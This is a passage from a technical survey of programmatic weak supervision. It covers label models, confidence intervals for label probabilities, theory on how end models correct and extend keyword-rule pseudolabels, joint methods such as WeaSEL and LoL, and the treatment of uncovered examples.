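How much the choice of label model matters also depends on the labeling functions. Zhang and colleagues generated keyword rules for two sets of reviews and comments, and scored the merged labels. When they selected the most accurate rules, all label models did about equally well. With rules that were strongly correlated, or much more accurate on some parts of the data than on others, the gaps were large, and data programming, MeTaL and FlyingSquid were clearly ahead. A team whose rules are all fairly good may therefore lose little by counting votes.

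### A label model trained in advance

The label models described so far have to be fitted to each new dataset. In *Learning Hyper Label Model for Programmatic Weak Supervision*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022) trained a single neural network to merge votes for any dataset. They assume only that, for each class, most labeling functions are better than random, so the functions need not be independent and their votes need not follow any particular distribution.

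For a given table of votes, only some assignments of true labels to the examples are consistent with this assumption. If nothing favors one consistent assignment over another, the average of them all is the estimate that minimizes expected squared error. Computing that average directly is impractical, because even 20 examples have about a million possible assignments. Wu and colleagues generated random vote tables with random true labels, kept the pairs that met the assumption (about one in five), and trained the network to predict the labels from the votes. They prove that with enough such pairs, the network's output approaches the average.

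This hyper label model's labels scored an average of 69.0 on WRENCH's 14 classification datasets, compared with 65.0 for majority vote and 65.5 for MeTaL. It took 0.2 seconds per dataset, compared with 73 for data programming. Five of the seven other label models in the comparison did worse than majority vote. More than half of the hyper model's four-point lead over majority vote comes from one dataset, which uses census records to predict income, where it scored 56.1 and majority vote scored 22.2. The two methods had identical scores on five of the other datasets.

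These figures measure the quality of the merged labels on the same data that the other label models were fitted to. They may not predict how well the end models perform, since MeTaL's lead in label quality did not carry over to the end models in WRENCH.

### Confidence intervals for label probabilities

A label model's probabilities can be wrong. If only 60% of the labels with a stated probability above 0.9 are correct, an end model trained on them learns from wrong labels marked as nearly certain. *Reliable Programmatic Weak Supervision with Confidence Intervals for Label Probabilities* (Álvarez, Mazuelas and colleagues, 2025) gives a way to check the probabilities for any group of examples without assuming that the labeling functions err independently.

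The method starts from a few facts about the labeling functions, such as how often they disagree and roughly how often each is wrong. It then considers every assignment of label probabilities consistent with these facts. For any group of examples, the interval runs from the lowest to the highest share of positives among these assignments.

In a small example, two rules, A and B, both vote on 1,000 reviews. Rule A is wrong on 70 to 130 of them and rule B on 120 to 180. They disagree on 200 reviews, which A labels positive and B labels negative. Exactly one rule is wrong on each of these, and on the other 800 the rules are either both right or both wrong, so B's total errors minus A's equal the number of positives minus the number of negatives among the 200. This difference is between 120 − 130 = −10 and 180 − 70 = 110, so between 95 and 155 of the 200 reviews are positive, or 48% to 78%. The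 2016 vote model, with accuracies of 90% and 85%, would give each of these reviews a 61% probability of being positive, without indicating how uncertain that figure is.

If the error ranges are all correct with probability 95%, then the intervals for all groups and labels are simultaneously correct with at least that probability. A user can therefore look at one group, then at a part of it, without weakening the guarantee. To get the ranges in their experiments, Álvarez and colleagues estimated the labeling functions' error rates from 100 hand-labeled examples per dataset. The intervals get narrower when the error ranges are narrower or when additional labeling functions provide new information.

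The intervals work with any label model's output. If a label model assigns some examples a probability above 0.9 of being positive, but the interval for the share that are actually positive is 50% to 70%, that cutoff is unsafe for choosing training data. Examples can also be grouped by their votes. A wide interval for reviews that nearly all rules label positive would mean that the team needs better or more rules for that class. The interval covers only the share of positives in a group, so it cannot be used to identify which labels are wrong.

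## When an end model can correct and extend its labels

Even a good label model assigns some wrong pseudolabels and leaves many examples unlabeled. The end model can do better only by using the examples' features, so a theory that explains this improvement has to describe how those features relate to the labeling functions' mistakes. For years, theories of programmatic weak supervision left out this relationship.

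### Bounds with no room for a gain

The 2016 guarantee by Ratner and colleagues relies on an independence condition, under which the features add no information about the true label once the labeling functions' votes are known.

*Fast and Three-rious* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced FlyingSquid, gives a later guarantee that replaces this condition with a penalty. It shows that the end model's error is at most the sum of two terms: how often the end model disagrees with labels drawn at random from the label model's probabilities, and the average gap between those probabilities and the truth, added up over the classes.

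Lang and colleagues worked out the second term for the two film-review rules. They assumed that both classes are equally common, that the rules cover and mislabel them equally often, and that the label model knows the rules' error rate. Let α be the share of covered examples with a wrong pseudolabel. (In the 2016 vote model, the same letter stood for a function's accuracy.) The label model then gives each merged label a probability of 1 − α. If the label is right, each class's probability is off by α, a total gap of 2α. If it is wrong, the gap is 2(1 − α). The average over covered examples is 4α(1 − α). On uncovered examples the label model gives each class 50%, and the gap is 1. With coverage *c*, the bound becomes

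error ≤ *c* · 4α(1 − α) + (1 − *c*).

At 50% coverage and α = 0.2, the bound is 0.5 × 0.64 + 0.5 = 0.82. Flipping a coin for every example would give an error of 0.5, and using the pseudolabels where they exist and coin flips elsewhere would give 0.35. Lang and colleagues left out the disagreement term to be generous to the bound. Including it would add at least 0.35 and push the bound above 1, where it rules out no error rate.

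The bound does not capture either kind of gain. On covered examples, 4α(1 − α) is larger than α whenever α is below 3/4, so the limit on the end model's error is above the error of its labels. On uncovered examples, the bound counts every prediction as a mistake. The simplified bound is also the same for every end model, even though the bag-of-words and SentenceBERT classifiers behaved very differently on the same pseudolabels.

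Another body of theory treats pseudolabels as true labels with random noise added, so a classifier can recover the true labels by following the majority among similar examples. This theory fits labeling functions badly because their mistakes are systematic. For any one review, the chance of a wrong label is either 0 or 1.

Theories of unrepresentative training data don't help with the uncovered examples either. Their standard remedy is to give extra weight to the kinds of training examples that are too rare, but the training set has no uncovered examples to reweight.

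### Neighbors, robustness and expansion

A better starting point came from self-training, in which a model learns from an earlier model's predictions and often becomes more accurate than that model. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, explained this with a property they called expansion, which requires any small set of examples from one class to have a neighborhood several times its size. Two examples are neighbors if small alterations can turn them into nearly the same input. If the factor is 5, the wrongly labeled examples have at least four times as many correctly labeled neighbors. A model that gives neighbors the same label cannot fit both groups, and the correct labels outnumber the wrong ones.

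Under these assumptions, if the factor is above 3, the new model's error is at most 2/(factor − 1) times the pseudolabels' error, plus a term for neighbors that belong to different classes. If the factor is 5 and there are no such neighbors, the new model's error is at most half the pseudolabels' error.

Two of the conditions fit labeling functions badly. The first is that the analysis counts a model as consistent on an example only if all of the example's neighbors get the same label, a demanding standard called adversarial robustness. The second is that pseudolabels must be right on more than two-thirds of each class. Lang and colleagues point out that an abstention must count as a mistake here, so the theorem requires coverage of at least two-thirds, whereas the film-review rules cover 6%.

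Lang and colleagues loosened both conditions. Their theory has three ingredients:

- **Neighborhoods.** Each example has a set of neighbors. For text, these could be all fluent paraphrases, or all texts whose SentenceBERT numbers are close. Any definition is allowed as long as the relation is mutual.
- **Robustness on average.** The end model must give most examples the same label as most of their neighbors, but a few exceptions around every example do no harm. Suppose an end model labels a review and a random paraphrase differently 2% of the time. Then at most 20% of reviews can have more than a tenth of their paraphrases labeled differently, since otherwise the average would exceed 2%.
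- **Expansion.** Take two groups of examples, A and B, from the same class. B expands to A with factor *k* if any sufficiently large part of B has neighbors that make up at least *k* times as large a share of A. If *k* is 0.8, for example, half of B has neighbors among at least 40% of A. On this scale *k* cannot exceed 1.

(Expansion in this sense is a property of the data, while coverage expansion is the end model's success on uncovered examples.)

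The only parts of B that matter are those the end model could produce, such as the set of examples it labels correctly. Expansion therefore depends on the type of end model as well as on the data. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* traces expansion to examples that contain both patterns the weak labeler can use and patterns only the stronger model can use.

When Lang and colleagues allow a few exceptions around each example, they also need a stricter form of expansion. The neighborhood has to stay large even without a small fraction of the links between neighbors. Otherwise, the expansion could depend entirely on a few unusual links, and the end model might be inconsistent on those same links.

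### Why copying a mistake costs the end model elsewhere

Review 3 ends with "an incredible burden" and has the wrong pseudolabel, positive. Changing the phrase to "a horrible burden" gives a neighbor with the same meaning and the right pseudolabel, negative. An end model that treats paraphrases alike must either label both negative, contradicting review 3's pseudolabel, or label both positive, contradicting the neighbor's. To match both pseudolabels, a model would have to change its answer when a single word changes.

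Lang and colleagues use this to show that if the end model is right and robust on some share of the correctly labeled examples, it is also right on at least *k* times that share of the wrongly labeled ones. Suppose 20% of the covered examples in a class have wrong pseudolabels and *k* is 0.8. An end model that is right on 90% of the correctly labeled examples, and robust everywhere, must be right on at least 72% of the wrongly labeled ones. Its error is at most 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 28% = 13.6%, compared with 20% for the pseudolabels.

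In practice nobody knows how often the end model is right, but one can count how often it disagrees with its pseudolabels. The correction theorem is therefore stated in terms of disagreement. For the covered examples of one class, let

- α be the share with wrong pseudolabels, which must be below one half,
- *d* be the share on which the end model disagrees with the pseudolabel,
- *u* be the share on which the end model is not robust,
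- *k* be the expansion from the correctly labeled examples to the wrongly labeled ones.

Then

true error ≤ [2α / (1 − 2α)] · *u* + *d* + α(1 − 3*k*/2).

Without expansion and with a fully robust model, this is just *d* + α, which holds for any classifier: the end model can be wrong only where it matches a wrong pseudolabel or departs from its pseudolabel. Expansion lowers the limit by up to one and a half times α. The bound is below α, which means guaranteed correction, when

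*d* + [2α / (1 − 2α)] · *u* < 1.5*k*α.

So the end model must fit its pseudolabels fairly well and be consistent across neighbors. The theorem also requires that the model be non-robust or disagree with the pseudolabels on at most (1 − α + 3*k*α)/4 of the class's covered examples. Sets containing up to a share *q* of the correctly labeled examples don't need to expand, but *q* must be below ¾(1 − 2α).

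Less disagreement with the pseudolabels gives a better bound, but an end model that copies them exactly (*d* = 0), and so corrects nothing, cannot also be robust. With α = 0.2 and *k* = 0.8, it would be non-robust on more than 32% of the covered examples, too many for the theorem to apply.

α must be below one half. If more than half of a class's covered examples have wrong pseudolabels, a model that labels neighbors alike will fit its training labels best by mislabeling the whole group, which spreads the mistakes instead of correcting them.

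### From covered to uncovered examples

Deleting the adjective from review 3 leaves a text that ends with "a burden", and no rule votes on it. The version with "horrible" is still a neighbor and has a correct pseudolabel. If an end model labels the uncovered version positive and treats the two versions alike, it will also label the "horrible" version positive, which disagrees with the pseudolabel. Low disagreement with the pseudolabels on covered examples therefore limits the errors on uncovered ones.

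With expansion from the uncovered to the correctly labeled examples alone, the limit is

error on uncovered ≤ *u* + max(*q*, *d* / [*k*(1 − α)]),

where *u* is now the non-robust share of the uncovered examples. Pockets of examples smaller than *q* may have no useful neighbors at all, so the end model could get all of those wrong. This is why the bound can never fall below *q*.

The main coverage theorem assumes, in addition, that uncovered examples have their proper share of neighbors with wrong pseudolabels. It gives

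error on uncovered ≤ [1 + α / (1 − 2α)] · *u* + max(*q*, (*d* − *k*α) / [*k*(1 − 2α)]).

The subtraction makes this bound much tighter. Suppose α is 0.2, *k* is 1, and the end model is fully robust and disagrees with 26% of the pseudolabels. A perfect end model would disagree with 20% of them, because that many are wrong, so only the other 6 percentage points indicate mistakes by the end model. The bound is 0.06 / 0.6 = 10%, compared with 32.5% from the simpler formula. When *k* is 1 and *q* is 0, the theorem reproduces a classic result on co-training, where the labeler and the learner use separate parts of each example.

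Both theorems concern all possible examples, as if the training set were unlimited. Applying them to a finite training set also requires standard learning theory to show that disagreement on the training examples is close to disagreement on new ones.

### The film-review test

Lang and colleagues computed the bounds for the linear classifier on SentenceBERT. They trained it five times, each time on a random 80% of the covered training reviews. The table gives the largest disagreement and error over the five runs.

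| | Covered, negative | Covered, positive | Uncovered, negative | Uncovered, positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong pseudolabels (α) | 0.11 | 0.33 | no pseudolabels | no pseudolabels |
| Disagreement with pseudolabels (*d*) | 0.12 | 0.29 | | |
| Measured expansion (*k*) | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.16 and 0.98 | 0.75 and 0.55 |
| Upper bound on the error | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| End model's actual error | 0.04 | 0.35 | 0.16 | 0.29 |

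(For uncovered reviews, the first expansion figure is toward correctly labeled reviews and the second toward wrongly labeled ones.)

On covered negative reviews, the bound is lower than the pseudolabels' error, which predicts correction, and the end model did correct its labels. On covered positive reviews, the bound is higher than the pseudolabels' error, so it makes no prediction. The end model's accuracy on those reviews averaged 69.1% over five runs, compared with 67.1% for the rules, but the standard deviation was 4.6 points and the worst run showed no correction.

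The end model still disagreed with the rules on some covered positive reviews. In a two-class task, each disagreement either corrects a wrong label or makes a right one wrong. The table's figures imply that, per 100 covered positive reviews, the end model corrected about 13 or 14 of the 33 wrong labels and made about 15 or 16 of the 67 right ones wrong. Per 100 covered negative reviews, it corrected nine or ten of the 11 wrong labels and made two or three right ones wrong. These counts are rough because the largest disagreement and the largest error may come from different runs.

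The tabulated bounds for covered reviews come from a tighter version of the correction theorem. With *k*′ = *k* / (1 − α + *k*α), it is

true error ≤ [*d* − α(2*k*′ − 1) + 2*k*′α*u*] / (1 − 2*k*′α).

For covered negative reviews, *k*′ is 0.86 and the bound is 0.05 if *u* is zero, compared with 0.09 from the simpler version. For a fully robust end model, the tighter version guarantees correction when *d* is below 2*k*′α(1 − α). The measured *d* is 0.12 for the negative reviews, below the threshold of 0.17, but 0.29 for the positive ones, above the threshold of 0.26.

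Lang and colleagues left *u* out of all four bounds, so the figures are what the theorems would guarantee for a perfectly robust model. This makes little difference for covered negative reviews, because their bound would stay below 0.11 until about a quarter of the reviews were non-robust. But uncovered negative reviews have an expansion of only 0.16 toward correctly labeled reviews, so the theorem applies only if no more than about 2% of them are non-robust, and nobody measured how many are.

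The reported error of 0.04 is supposed to be the worst of five runs, but the same paper gives an average accuracy of 95.5% for these reviews, which is an error of 0.045. The worst run's error was therefore probably slightly above 0.04, and close to or above the bound.

On uncovered reviews, both error bounds are lower than the error of random guessing, and the actual errors are lower still, but the class with the lower bound has the higher actual error. Without the extra assumption about wrongly labeled neighbors, the simpler formula would give bounds of 0.84 and 0.58 from the same measurements, both worse than guessing.

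Since the rules covered so few reviews, most of the practical gain was on reviews they didn't cover. The end model's overall accuracy was 81.8%, compared with 89.4% for the same classifier trained on clean labels.

### Measuring expansion with paraphrases

Expansion is a property of all the reviews that could exist, so it is hard to measure on a dataset. In a few thousand reviews, hardly any two are paraphrases. Wei and colleagues had the same difficulty with images. They could find correctly classified neighbors for misclassified images by searching everything an image generator could produce. When they searched a set of 100,000 generated images instead, the closest matches were much further away.

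Lang and colleagues therefore generated neighbors for real reviews. They produced an uncovered neighbor by having a paraphrase model rewrite a covered review with "incredible" and "horrible" blocked. GPT-4 then paraphrased a sentence of the result to include the opposite trigger word, which produced a covered neighbor with the opposite pseudolabel. They used a classifier trained on clean labels to discard any paraphrase whose sentiment seemed to have changed.

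The estimate of *k* for correction is the smallest expansion measured across the five trained end models. For each model, the expansion is calculated for the set of correctly labeled reviews that the model got right. It equals the share of wrongly labeled reviews whose generated neighbor is in that set, divided by the share of correctly labeled reviews that are in the set.

The estimate for any set is reliable given enough reviews. Lang and colleagues proved that the sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of reviews, more slowly for more flexible models. The search is less reliable, because the theorem requires the smallest ratio over every set the end model could produce, and five training runs examine only five sets. The true minimum may be lower, which would make the real bounds looser than the published ones. But each review contributes just one generated neighbor,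 so every ratio is an underestimate. It isn't clear which error is larger.

The check also requires true labels, first to separate right pseudolabels from wrong ones and then to filter the paraphrases. A team with those labels could measure the end model's error directly. The experiment is useful evidence that expansion explains the gain, though it covers only one pair of rules on one dataset. It can't predict the gain for a pipeline that has no true labels.

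The earlier theorem of Wei and colleagues requires expansion in the other direction, from wrongly to correctly labeled examples, with a factor above α/(1 − α) on the scale used by Lang and colleagues. In the same measurements, this factor was 0.17 for negative reviews, above the threshold of 0.12, and 0.32 for positive reviews, below the threshold of 0.49. The theorem therefore applies only to the negative reviews.

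### Later tests

Few researchers have computed these bounds on other data. Bai, Li and colleagues (2025) tested them in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Enables Fully Automated De Novo Training*, where they trained an end model to outline cell nuclei in images of rat brains. They generated pseudolabels with SAM, a general-purpose model for outlining objects, then removed duplicate and merged outlines with hand-written filters. The theorem they applied is about classification, so they counted each outline as right or wrong by its overlap with one that a person had checked.

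The pseudolabels had an error of 0.19 and the end model an error of 0.16, so there was some correction. A measured expansion of 0.43, disagreement of 0.17 and non-robust share of 0.15 gave a bound of 0.32. Bai and colleagues call this reasonably close to the actual error, but it is well above the pseudolabel error of 0.19, so the bound did not predict the correction. It is also hardly better than the 0.36 from adding disagreement and pseudolabel error without any theory. Of the two tests, only this one included the non-robust share, but setting that share to zero would lower the bound only to 0.24. The bound was high mainly because the expansion was low.

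The confidence intervals of Álvarez and colleagues concern the quality of the merged labels, not the performance of an end model trained on them. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) study pseudolabels from a trained model in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* They show that an end model's gain over its labeler can disappear when a minority group's share differs between the data that trained the labeler and the data it labels. The expansion theorems have not yet been tested on a large set of labeling functions with many overlaps and conflicts, which is what most real pipelines use.

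### What a team can change

SentenceBERT beat the bag-of-words model by 4.5 points with clean labels (89.4% compared with 84.9%) and by almost 32 points with pseudolabels (81.8% compared with 50.1%). Comparing representations on clean labels can therefore badly understate how much the choice matters in a weakly supervised pipeline. A good representation puts texts with the same meaning close together and makes the trigger words hard to isolate, so the end model would have to separate close neighbors to copy the rules.

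A cruder way to get a similar effect is to delete the trigger words from the end model's input. The bag-of-words model could then no longer reproduce the two rules by weighting two words. However, the end model would also lose any real information those words carry about the label, and it may still learn to reproduce the rules from other words in the text.

**Regularization.** Lang and colleagues used weight decay, which works much like L2 regularization, and did not tune its strength. Weight decay does not involve neighbors, but consistency regularization adds a penalty whenever the model labels an example and an altered copy differently, which lowers *u* directly. In the theory of Wei and colleagues, the right balance between this penalty and the fit to the pseudolabels depends on the expansion factor. A team won't know that factor, so in practice it has to tune the balance.

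Useful alterations change or remove whatever made the labeling function vote, while preserving the true class. If paraphrases of review 3 all keep the word "incredible", the rule gives them the same wrong label, and an end model that is consistent across them corrects nothing. There seems to be less reason to train against worst-case alterations. Lang and colleagues cite experiments in which such training did little for correction or coverage expansion, and both occur without it.

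Stopping training early may leave some wrong pseudolabels unlearned, because neural networks often learn broad patterns before they memorize exceptions. Lang and colleagues held out 20% of the covered training reviews and used the pseudolabels on those reviews to decide when to stop. This protects against memorizing individual reviews, but not against learning the rule itself. The held-out pseudolabels contain the same systematic mistakes, so an exact copy of the rule would get a perfect score. Using clean labels to decide when to stop avoids this problem. Lang and colleagues say this is common in published work and improves results considerably. However, those results then depend partly on clean labels.

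Early stopping also has no general guarantee. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization (2025)* shows that, in a regression setting, training briefly on weak labels does not converge to the true answer, even with unlimited data.

Two warning signs can be detected without clean labels. The first is a low rate of disagreement between the end model and its pseudolabels on held-out covered examples. An end model that disagrees with 1% of its pseudolabels can have corrected at most 1% of them, so a rate near zero means that it has essentially copied them. A high rate does not by itself show that the model corrected errors, as the covered positive reviews illustrate. The second sign is that predictions often change when a neutral word replaces a trigger word, in which case the end model is probably still relying on the rule.

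## Training in two stages or end to end

A two-stage pipeline finalizes the pseudolabels before training the end model. The end model's predictions may differ from some pseudolabels, but the pipeline never uses those differences to update the label model.

Most label models also have only the votes to work with, so they treat reviews 1 and 3 in the film example alike, although the words "did not enjoy" in review 3 make the "incredible" rule's vote doubtful. The team knows which word triggers each rule's vote, but the pipeline never passes this to the end model.

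Joint methods try to recover some of this information by training the end model and the merging step together. However, a label model can use features without joint training. The label model that did best on WRENCH's tagging datasets uses them, and its training finishes before the end model's training starts.

### How WeaSEL works

Rühling Cachay, Boecking and Dubrawski (2021), in *End-to-End Weak Supervision*, introduced WeaSEL, which trains two neural networks side by side. One is an ordinary end model that reads only the example's features. The other, the encoder, reads the features and the votes, and gives each labeling function a weight for that one example. The weights are positive and add up to 1. For two classes and *m* labeling functions, the merged label is

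probability of positive = 1 / (1 + exp[−√*m* · (*w*₊ − *w*₋)]),

where *w*₊ is the total weight of the functions that voted positive and *w*₋ the total weight of those that voted negative. The factor √*m* is there because each weight would otherwise be tiny when there are many functions.

With the two film-review rules, *m* is 2. If the encoder gives the "incredible" rule a weight of 0.9 in review 1, that review is positive with probability 0.78. If it gives the same rule a weight of 0.1 in review 3, the probability is 0.54. The rest of the weight goes to the "horrible" rule, which has no effect because it abstained. Review 1 then pulls the end model toward "positive" about eight times as hard as review 3 does. The encoder cannot make review 3 negative, because no rule voted negative.

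At each training step, the end model moves toward the encoder's label and the encoder moves toward the end model's prediction. Suppose the end model has learned from other reviews that "did not enjoy" indicates a negative review. Its prediction for review 3 will be low, and the encoder can match it by giving the "incredible" rule less weight for that review. After training, only the end model is used.

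### Preventing empty agreement

Two networks trained only to agree could both label every example positive. The main safeguard is that the encoder can only weight votes. If every vote on a review is negative, no set of positive weights will make the label positive. The encoder's initial random weights are also roughly equal, so training starts close to a majority vote. Finally, each network treats the other's output as a fixed label during an update.

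Rühling Cachay and colleagues removed these safeguards one at a time on four tasks. F1 fell by 10 to 19 points when they allowed negative weights, and by 6 to 7 points when they no longer held the outputs fixed.

They acknowledge that bad solutions are still possible, such as the encoder putting nearly all its weight on a single rule that the end model can easily copy. They saw training collapse only when it ran for too long, and they recommend a small clean validation set to decide when to stop. If none is available, they suggest a setting that spreads the weights more evenly but slightly lowers F1.

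### WeaSEL's results

The table gives the F1 of the same end model under different training methods. The triplet column shows the best result from several triplet estimators.

| Task (labeling functions) | Majority vote | Snorkel | Triplet | WeaSEL | Clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spouses (9) | 40.7 | 48.8 | 49.9 | 52.0 | not available |
| Professor or teacher (99) | 85.4 | 85.1 | 82.6 | 87.0 | 90.7 |
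| IMDb (12) | 74.1 | 74.5 | 73.2 | 77.2 | 86.7 |
| IMDb (136) | 80.9 | 82.2 | 79.0 | 82.1 | 86.7 |
| Amazon reviews (175) | 84.2 | 80.5 | 79.4 | 86.6 | 92.9 |

WeaSEL has the highest score on four of the five tasks. Its advertised gain of up to 6.1 points is its lead over Snorkel on Amazon reviews, where plain majority vote also beat Snorkel. Against the best two-stage method on each task, WeaSEL's lead is at most 2.8 points and averages 1.7. Every method had between 250 and 2,811 clean validation examples to choose settings.

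Little of the gain seems to come from learning which inputs each rule labels reliably. When the encoder received only the rules' votes, F1 fell by 1.2 and 1.4 points on two tasks and stayed the same on two others. Feedback from the end model mattered more, since training the encoder instead of keeping its random initial weights added 2 to 6 points on every task.

WeaSEL's advantage is clearest when sources are bad or duplicated. In one test on the film reviews, Rühling Cachay and colleagues took a rule that votes positive on "excellent" and made it vote negative whenever it would have abstained. They then added as many as ten copies of this misleading rule. WeaSEL's score held steady, while the other methods' scores dropped quickly.

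In another test, one labeling function gave the true label and the other labeled at random. Even with 2,000 copies of the random one, WeaSEL's end model did about as well as one trained on the true labels. End models trained with Snorkel or a triplet estimator did no better than chance. Those label models assume independent errors, so agreement among the copies raises their estimated accuracy.

The coin-flip test suits WeaSEL unusually well because an end model cannot predict coin flips from text, so it can learn to match only the accurate source. Real rules make mistakes that depend on the wording of the text, and an end model can learn those mistakes. The "excellent" test is closer to this situation, so it is better evidence.

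On images labeled by 59 crowd workers, joint training mattered less than the choice of loss. Replacing the usual loss with one designed for crowdsourcing raised WeaSEL's accuracy from 82.5% to 86.4% and Snorkel's from 82.9% to 85.2%.

### Losses over Labels

Sam and Kolter (2022), in *Losses over Labels*, question whether the end model needs merged labels. Their method, LoL, turns each labeling function into a loss that penalizes the end model for disagreeing with that function's vote. For each example, it averages the losses of the functions that voted.

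The simple version of LoL is equivalent to training on the shares of the votes. For example, if two functions vote positive and one votes negative, the average of their logarithmic losses is the noise-aware loss with *p* = ⅔. Sam and Kolter prove that this equivalence holds in general.

The new ingredient is knowledge of how each rule decides. If a rule votes positive on "delicious", the end model's positive score should rise when that word is present. LoL measures the slope of the score with respect to the word and adds the penalty

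α · max(0, *c* − slope)²,

where *c* is the smallest slope that escapes the penalty and α sets the penalty's strength. With *c* = 0.5 and a slope of 0.3, the penalty is 0.04α. Computing it takes no clean labels, though choosing *c* and α does.

This differs from the earlier advice to stop the end model from relying on trigger words because the two address different problems. An end model trained on plenty of data may learn only the trigger words, while one trained on very little may miss even those and pick up accidental patterns instead. LoL sets a minimum for the trigger word's influence but leaves the model free to learn from other words.

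The results fit this explanation. When Sam and Kolter trained on 100 unlabeled examples, LoL was the most accurate method on all five of their text datasets. It led by 8.5 points on news topics and by one or two points on film reviews, business reviews and YouTube comments. With the full training sets, the slope penalty added only 0.7 points on average.

The table shows accuracy with the full training sets. ChemProt is a dataset of relations between chemicals and proteins.

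| Dataset | Majority vote | MeTaL | WeaSEL | LoL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 82.3 | 82.7 | 74.8 | 83.4 |
| ChemProt | 51.4 | 51.0 | 50.1 | 52.9 |
| IMDb | 80.8 | 82.1 | 75.2 | 81.8 |
| Yelp | 77.1 | 77.7 | 79.7 | 75.9 |
| YouTube | 92.9 | 91.0 | 91.7 | 94.2 |
| Average | 76.9 | 76.9 | 74.3 | 77.6 |

Training without a label model can reduce accuracy when some sources are much better than others. Sam and Kolter also tried LoL on animal photographs, with sources that detect attributes such as color. LoL reached 77.9% accuracy in telling raccoons from rats, compared with 94.9% for MeTaL. LoL rose to 96.4% when they weighted its losses by accuracies that MeTaL had estimated, but this requires fitting a label model first.

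### Adding a few clean labels

Joint training can also include clean labels. In *Integrated Weak Learning*, a 2022 method, the end model predicts the probability of each possible true class, and the label model gives the probability of each vote given each class. Training combines the two to maximize the probability of the observed votes. A second loss covers the clean examples, and the user sets the weight of each loss.

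In this method the label model must not have free access to the features. If it did, it could predict the "incredible" rule's votes directly from the text, leaving nothing for the end model to explain. WeaSEL's encoder does take the features as input, but it can use them only to weight the labeling functions' votes.

Clean labels can improve a two-stage pipeline too. *Weak Supervision for Improved Precision in Search Systems* (2025) describes a search system that fits the merging step on a small hand-labeled set and then trains the end model separately. Another option is to train the end model first on pseudolabels and then on the clean labels. Zhang, Cai and colleagues did this with four label models in *Stronger Than You Think* (2025). On ChemProt, accuracies ranged from 60.6% to 62.5% with 100 clean labels and from 81.3% to 82.0% with 1,607, so a better merging step could have added little.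 On detecting unfair clauses in terms-of-service documents, where over 90% of the sentences belong to one class, the gap between the best and worst label models was still 23 F1 points with 200 clean labels.

### Comparisons by other researchers

Other researchers have gotten worse results with WeaSEL. In Sam and Kolter's table above, it trails majority vote on four of five datasets, by as much as 7.5 points. *WeCheck* (2022), which trains a model to detect factual inconsistencies in text, tried several ways of merging a few sources, and WeaSEL did worse than both majority vote and a plain average.

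It isn't clear why these results differ from the original ones. The rules were different, even for reviews from the same collection, and Sam and Kolter list no tuning of the settings specific to WeaSEL. They had no obvious reason to favor majority vote over WeaSEL, although they were promoting their own method.

WRENCH did not include WeaSEL but tested two older joint methods. Denoise, which also weights votes with a neural network, averaged 65.8 on the 14 classification datasets. A similar small network trained on majority vote's soft labels averaged 70.2 and scored higher on 11 of them. Three datasets account for about two-thirds of the gap, and Denoise had the best result of any method on the dataset for detecting commercials in video. On the tagging datasets, a joint method called ConNet trailed majority vote by 3.7 points with an LSTM and by 1.8 with BERT. WRENCH is not entirely neutral,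 because Ratner, who co-wrote it, also created Snorkel.

More recent work is better evidence of what people use than of what scores best. *Stronger Than You Think* uses majority vote by default and tests no joint model. *Structured Exploration and Exploitation of Label Functions for Automated Data Annotation* (2026) generates labeling functions automatically and merges their votes with Snorkel, citing simplicity and reproducibility.

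### What separate stages make easier

Merged labels are useful in themselves. A team can inspect them before starting a long training run, for instance with the confidence intervals of Álvarez and colleagues. *SALUS* (2026) uses a label model to find mistakes in benchmarks for translating questions into database queries, with the merged score for each benchmark answer serving as an estimate of whether it is correct.

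Separate stages also make it faster to revise the rules. After each change, a team can refit a label model in seconds or minutes, while WeaSEL requires retraining the end model. Rühling Cachay and colleagues suggest developing the rules with a fast label model, then switching to WeaSEL.

The same pseudolabels can train any end model, including models that don't learn in small steps and so can't train alongside an encoder. LoL's slope penalty is even more restrictive because the end model's input must contain the features that the rules use. Sam and Kolter therefore used bag-of-words input for text. On the same five datasets, BERT trained on majority vote's soft labels averaged 80.6 in WRENCH, compared with 77.6 for LoL. The two experiments differ in other ways, but using a pretrained end model may well improve results more than the slope penalty does.

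Zhang and colleagues note in their survey that joint models can learn dependencies among rules without anyone specifying them. However, these models generally can't use dependencies that the team already knows about.

### Choosing a method

The sensible starting point is to fine-tune a strong pretrained end model on labels from majority vote or MeTaL. A joint method is worth the extra work only if it outperforms that baseline on the same clean validation examples.

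WeaSEL is worth trying when many rules overlap and some may be near-copies or badly wrong. It is less promising when most covered examples have only one vote, since the encoder can then change the confidence of a label but not its class. A team can check this by counting the votes on each example. It can also compare each rule's accuracy on different kinds of development examples, such as short and long reviews, to find out whether the features could help. If each rule's accuracy hardly varies, the encoder has little to learn from the text. The team also needs enough clean examples to notice when training starts to collapse.

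LoL suits projects with only a few hundred unlabeled examples and simple keyword rules. If the rules differ greatly in accuracy, its losses should be weighted, which requires fitting a label model that LoL otherwise doesn't need.

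## Using the examples that no labeling function covers

If no labeling function votes on an example, no method of merging votes can help with it. In *Self-Training with Weak Supervision*, Karamanolakis, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021) found that, on average across six datasets, 40% of the training examples had no votes and another 26% had only one.

Most pipelines drop the uncovered examples before training the end model. The model may still classify similar examples well later, as the coverage theorem explains, but it learns nothing from the dropped ones. A team can instead put them all in a default class, copy labels from similar covered examples, or have the end model label them and then retrain it on those labels.

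### Dropping examples or using a default class

Suppose a team has 1,000 reviews, half of them positive. Its labeling functions label 60% of the negative reviews but only 20% of the positive ones, and every label they assign is correct.

| Treatment of uncovered reviews | Labeled positive | Labeled negative | Wrong labels | Share labeled positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 100 | 300 | 0 | 25% |
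| Call them negative | 100 | 900 | 400 | 10% |
| Call them positive | 700 | 300 | 200 | 70% |

Suppose 100 reviews have similar wording, 80 of them are positive, and the rules vote at the same rates among them. If uncovered reviews count as negative, only 16 of the 100 have a positive label, so an end model that makes the same prediction for all of them will predict negative. It would do so even if all 100 were positive, because only 20 would have a positive label.

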